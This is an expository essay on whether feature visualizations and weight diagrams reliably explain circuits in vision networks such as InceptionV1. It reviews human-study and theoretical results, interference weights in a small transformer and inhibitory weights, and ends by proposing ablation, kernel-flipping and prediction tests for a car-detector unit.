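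Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether feature visualizations help people understand what causes a unit to activate. They made two versions of a photograph by covering part of it with a 90×90-pixel square, once where the square lowered the unit's activation most and once where it lowered it least. Participants had to pick the version that activated the unit more. Someone who knows that a unit responds to an eye, and not to the whole face, should be able to tell which square lowers the activation more.

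The visualizations helped only a little. Crowdworkers scored 60% with no example images and 67% with visualizations. They scored 66–67% with photographs, with a mixture of photographs and visualizations, or with photographs blurred except at the most important patch. Simply choosing the version that left the main object visible would have scored 63%. The two first authors, who designed the task, did only slightly better than the crowdworkers.

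These numbers count against feature visualization, but the task has limits. A 90-pixel square is coarse in an image 224 pixels wide, and accuracy tended to be higher when the two squares differed more in their effect. The experiment also used only units from the 3×3 and pooling branches, so it didn't test the curve detectors of mixed3b, the six dog-head units of mixed4b or the car unit mixed4c:447, which all belong to 5×5 branches.

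Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the easier task on nine networks, with 84 random units from each. Photographs helped participants more than visualizations did in every network where they tried both, and no newer network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (InceptionV1). They point out that developers had tuned the visualization method mostly on GoogLeNet, so the method probably works near its best on InceptionV1.

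For two other networks, ResNet-50 and a version of it trained on far more images, the researchers also used less extreme test photographs. When these came from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activations, accuracy fell sharply with photographs as examples and almost to chance with visualizations.

A rough calculation suggests why. Take a unit that fires in 11% of cases, as mixed3b:379 does, with activations that fall off exponentially around a mean of s. The share of all cases above a level t is then

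0.11 · e^(−t/s)

The strongest activation in 50,000 cases is about 8.6s, the 99th percentile is 2.4s and the 95th is 0.8s. At the 85th percentile the unit is inactive. The top example images therefore show activations several times stronger than most of those the unit produces when active, and the same description may not fit both. Cammarata's labelled photographs for mixed3b:379 are valuable largely because they cover the whole range, but there is no such sample for the dog-head and car units.

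### Whether a visualization takes the same path as a photograph

A picture could also activate the right unit by the wrong route. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, compared the activations that photographs and visualizations produce throughout InceptionV1. They visualized the units of the last layer, each of which stands for one known category. For every earlier layer they measured the rank correlation between two lists of activations and scaled it:

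similarity = (r_vis − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff)

Here r_vis compares photographs of a category with visualizations of it, r_same compares photographs within a category, and r_diff compares photographs from different categories. A value of 1 means the network processes a visualization of a cat like another photograph of a cat. A value of 0 means the visualization resembles cat photographs no more than a photograph of a pizza does.

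The value stayed near zero through the first two-thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these visualizations do not explain how the network processes natural images. They accept that a good visualization might differ from a photograph in its low-level features, but say the two ought to match on object parts in the middle layers.

It is less clear how far this result applies to the circuits. The check used only category units, whose visualizations are optimized through every layer of the network, while the visualization of a curve unit in mixed3b is optimized through five. In early layers, two cat photographs may also have little in common beyond what any two photographs share, which would make the denominator small and the measure noisy. Still, the dog-head and car circuits lie in the middle of the network, where the category visualizations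 did badly. It would be worth running the same comparison on hidden units there, for example by testing whether the visualization of mixed4c:447 excites the window and wheel units in the same proportions as a photograph of a car.

Geirhos and colleagues also show that someone who can alter a network can make its visualizations display unrelated pictures while hardly changing its accuracy. Nobody suspects that InceptionV1 was altered this way, but the demonstration proves that a unit's visualization can be completely unrelated to how the unit behaves on photographs.

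Their mathematical argument makes the same point without an adversary. At best, visualization finds the images where a unit's response f is largest and smallest, along with the two values f_max and f_min. Anyone can then guess the midpoint for every other image and never be wrong by more than

(f_max − f_min) / 2

Geirhos and colleagues prove that no cleverer rule can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general. For any rule, there is another network with the same two extreme images and values for which the rule's error is at least as large on some image. Guaranteeing a smaller error requires strong prior knowledge about the function.

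This result concerns the worst-case image and network, and trained networks may behave much better. Circuit researchers can also get the required knowledge from the weights. But they use visualizations to interpret those weights, so the argument may be circular. The curve circuit avoids this problem because it can be traced down to conv2d0, whose weights act directly on pixels and can be interpreted without labels. The car circuit is traced only to mixed4b, so its labels still depend on visualizations.

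Newer methods may produce better pictures. *VITAL* (2025) reports that 58 participants found its visualizations much easier to understand than those of other methods, even without reference images to help them work out the meaning. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) compares the method that the thread used with a newer one, MACO, in an occlusion task with 174 participants. Both the visualization condition and the network significantly affected how often people chose correctly. That experiment again used units from the output layer, so it doesn't show whether labels in the middle of a network are reliable.

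Geirhos and colleagues advise using visualizations to explore and not to confirm, and always with other evidence such as dataset examples. The Clarity team worked in much the same way. It changed its reading of mixed4a:143 from a dog's head to fur after looking at diverse visualizations and photographs, and it used drawn curves to test a label that pictures had suggested. Showing both kinds of image is not enough, since the mixture gave the crowdworkers no advantage over either kind alone. The benefit comes from finding an image for which two explanations, such as a clock and a bare arc, predict different responses, and then testing the unit on it.

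### The long tail of small weights

Even if every label is correct, a diagram of a unit's strongest inputs omits the many small weights, and *Visualizing Weights* leaves open how much they matter.

Weights that look unimportant individually can together contribute less than a unit's few large inputs or far more, depending on how much their contributions cancel. Suppose that three named inputs each add 1 to a unit's pre-activation on some photograph, and that each of the other 509 units in the layer adds or subtracts 0.05. If the signs are random, the small contributions typically sum to about √509 × 0.05, or 1.1. If the signs all agree, they sum to about 25, more than eight times as much as the named inputs.

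The tail of small weights may add little information even when its total contribution is large. If that contribution is about the same on every photograph, it acts like a bias term, and a researcher can replace it with its average. The tail is part of the detector if its contribution changes with the content of the photograph. A neuron's response to a second feature that appears in one photograph in a thousand could depend entirely on small weights. Attribution over many photographs would distinguish these possibilities.

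### Large weights that do harm

The opposite worry is that a large weight may have no function. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) measured this in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, using a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from a vocabulary of 4,096. They rewrote the model as a set of direct connections, called virtual weights, between tokens, positions, features and outputs. Like expanded weights, virtual weights are products of the model's actual matrices.

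Everything a token contributes has to pass through a list of 256 numbers. The direct connections from each possible token to each possible next token form a table of about 16.8 million entries, but the table is computed from two matrices that together hold only 2.1 million numbers. Training therefore can't set each entry separately, and making one entry large makes some others larger too. Turner and colleagues call connections that arise this way interference weights if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model.

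For example, the largest direct weight from the token "IN" pushes the model toward predicting "utions" as the next token. In the training text, "utions" never follows "IN", so any effect this weight has makes the prediction worse. Usually it has almost no effect, because other paths outweigh it.

To sort the weights, they used two measurements:

- Effectiveness is the size of a weight's effect on the model's output probabilities, averaged over the data.
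- Helpfulness is the average rise in the model's error when they remove the weight. It is negative if the model does better without it.

Both helpful and harmful weights occurred at every magnitude. For some features, such as one that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights were also the useful ones. For others, the largest weights were misleading. One feature fires on line breaks, but its largest positive inputs came from positions in the text, and a second path from the same positions nearly cancelled these inputs. The weight from the line-break token itself was hard to spot among many weak ones.

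A weight's effectiveness was a better guide than its size. Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, against a training loss of about 3.3, and the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful. But nearly half of the weights in a random sample were helpful on average, so discarding the interference would still leave tens of millions of weights to explain.

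None of these measurements were made on a convolutional network, but the cause also exists in InceptionV1 wherever there is a bottleneck between two layers. The 5×5 branch of mixed3b has 256 × 25 × 96 = 614,400 expanded weights, which come from 84,992 trained ones. That is about seven expanded weights for each trained weight, close to the ratio of eight in the transformer's table. The high-low frequency detectors have a much wider bottleneck, with a ratio of less than two. There is no bottleneck between conv2d1 and conv2d2, so training set each of those weights directly, but polysemantic units can still make them misleading.

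A convolutional kernel also has a spatial layout that can be checked, unlike a single number between two tokens. The kernels from early to late curve detectors follow the curve, and they rotate from one pair of units to the next. Accidental weights would be unlikely to repeat this pattern across a family of units. The pattern is better evidence for the circuit as a whole than for each of its inputs, because a bottleneck channel has one layout, which appears in the expanded kernel of every unit that feeds it. For example, if an unrelated unit leaks into the channel that carries wheels, its expanded kernel will show the same band of positive weights at the bottom.

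The transformer's proportions of helpful and harmful weights probably don't apply to InceptionV1. The transformer's features came from an imperfect decomposition, and its loss was still falling when training stopped, so longer training might have removed some of the harm. InceptionV1's bottlenecks also apply a ReLU, which can block small amounts of interference that a linear path would let through.

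### What negative weights do

Negative weights need more careful interpretation than positive ones. The ReLU sets every negative pre-activation to zero, so pushing an inactive unit further below zero doesn't change its output. Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) argue in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* that the images that inhibit a unit most are therefore a poor guide to what its negative weights are for.

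In a test of whether such images make sense to people, 48 participants saw six image crops that excite a feature, then had to pick another exciting crop and the most inhibiting one from a set of nine. They recognized the exciting crop well in conv2d0, mixed4a and mixed5a. They identified the inhibiting crop significantly better in conv2d0 than in the two later layers. In conv2d0, the inhibiting crop looks roughly like the exciting one with its colours reversed.

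Hamblin and colleagues propose studying maximally tense images instead, which excite and inhibit a unit strongly at the same time. They compute each earlier unit's attribution S_i, its activation multiplied by the gradient of the target unit, and add up the two signs separately:

E⁺ = Σ_i max(S_i, 0)

E⁻ = Σ_i max(−S_i, 0)

Before thresholding, a unit's activation is approximately E⁺ − E⁻, where E⁺ is the total excitation through its positive weights and E⁻ is the total inhibition through its negative weights. On a blank wall, both are near zero. On an image that strongly excites and inhibits the unit, both are large, and the unit would fire wrongly without the negative weights. For example, with E⁺ = 5, E⁻ = 4 and a threshold of 2, the unit outputs 0, but without the inhibition it would output 5 − 2 = 3.

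Some of the tense images for mixed3b:379 contain a curve in the preferred orientation and an opposing curve elsewhere in the window. These are easy to understand. In others, excitation and inhibition come from the same place, and the researchers found these harder to interpret.

A description of a negative weight should therefore include when it affects the unit's output. Opposing curves do inhibit mixed3b:379, but on most photographs with an opposing curve the unit would have been silent anyway. The weight matters only when something else, such as an echo in the early curve detectors, is exciting the unit. Likewise, the inhibition in the car circuit should matter for a jumble of windows and wheels, and hardly at all for a lawn.

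Superposition can produce tense images that have no such meaning. Hamblin and colleagues trained small networks to compute the absolute values of six independent inputs. With twelve hidden units, each output received attribution only from its own input. With fewer hidden units, unrelated inputs both excited and inhibited an output, and the two effects cancelled. The negative weights offset interference from the shared units and did not help define the feature.

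To see whether this happens in InceptionV1, they took 20 units per layer, collected the images with the largest attributions for each unit, and counted the distinct images. In early layers, most images were distinct. In deeper layers, the same images recurred across units, and some were among the top 100 for at least 15 of the 20 units. These recurring images each showed a single obvious subject, such as a dog's face, a bird or an emergency vehicle.

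Hamblin and colleagues read this as a sign of superposition, since a picture with one subject shouldn't involve so many unrelated units. For dogs, at least, another possible explanation is that the network has to tell about a hundred breeds apart, which may really require many units that respond to dogs or rule them out. Either way, negative weights are safer to interpret in early vision than in the middle layers. The mutual inhibition between left-facing and right-facing heads has a mirrored layout, which suggests it is a real part of the circuit, but some of its strength could still come from cleaning up interference between features.

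### Tests that would settle a disputed circuit

Changing the network can resolve these doubts, but further study of the same feature visualizations and weights won't. For example, the rival explanations of the car circuit predict different results when the network is changed.

Ablation is a simple first test. A researcher replaces the input from the window unit with its average value and measures how much the activation of mixed4c:447 falls on photographs of cars. Doing the same to other inputs with equally large weights provides a control. If the activation barely changes when all three named inputs are ablated, the tail of smaller weights or some other unnamed input is driving the unit. Measuring the network's accuracy as well would show whether the connection helps, which Turner and colleagues also asked about their virtual weights. A small effect on accuracy would not refute the circuit,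 since other units may detect cars too.

Editing the weights would test whether the car detector responds to windows above wheels, rather than to car parts in any arrangement. Flipping the unit's 5×5 kernel upside down changes where each weight applies but not its size. If the circuit diagram is right, the edited unit should prefer wheels above windows. If the unit responds to car parts wherever they appear, the edit should make little difference. Flipping only the weights from the three named inputs, and leaving the weights from all other inputs unchanged, would show how much of the preference those three explain. In the Circuits thread, the hand-built curve detectors come closest to such a test.

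Prediction on new images is the most demanding of the three. The researcher takes collages of upright windows, wheels and car bodies in various arrangements, and writes down the expected order of the unit's responses before measuring any of them. The set should include tense images and photographs from the middle of the unit's range, where the example images were the least reliable guide.

The human experiments could take the same form. One group of participants would get the labelled kernels of mixed4c:447, and another would get nine photographs of cars. If the kernels are informative, the first group should do better on the collages, because none of the photographs shows how the unit responds when the wheels are on the roof.
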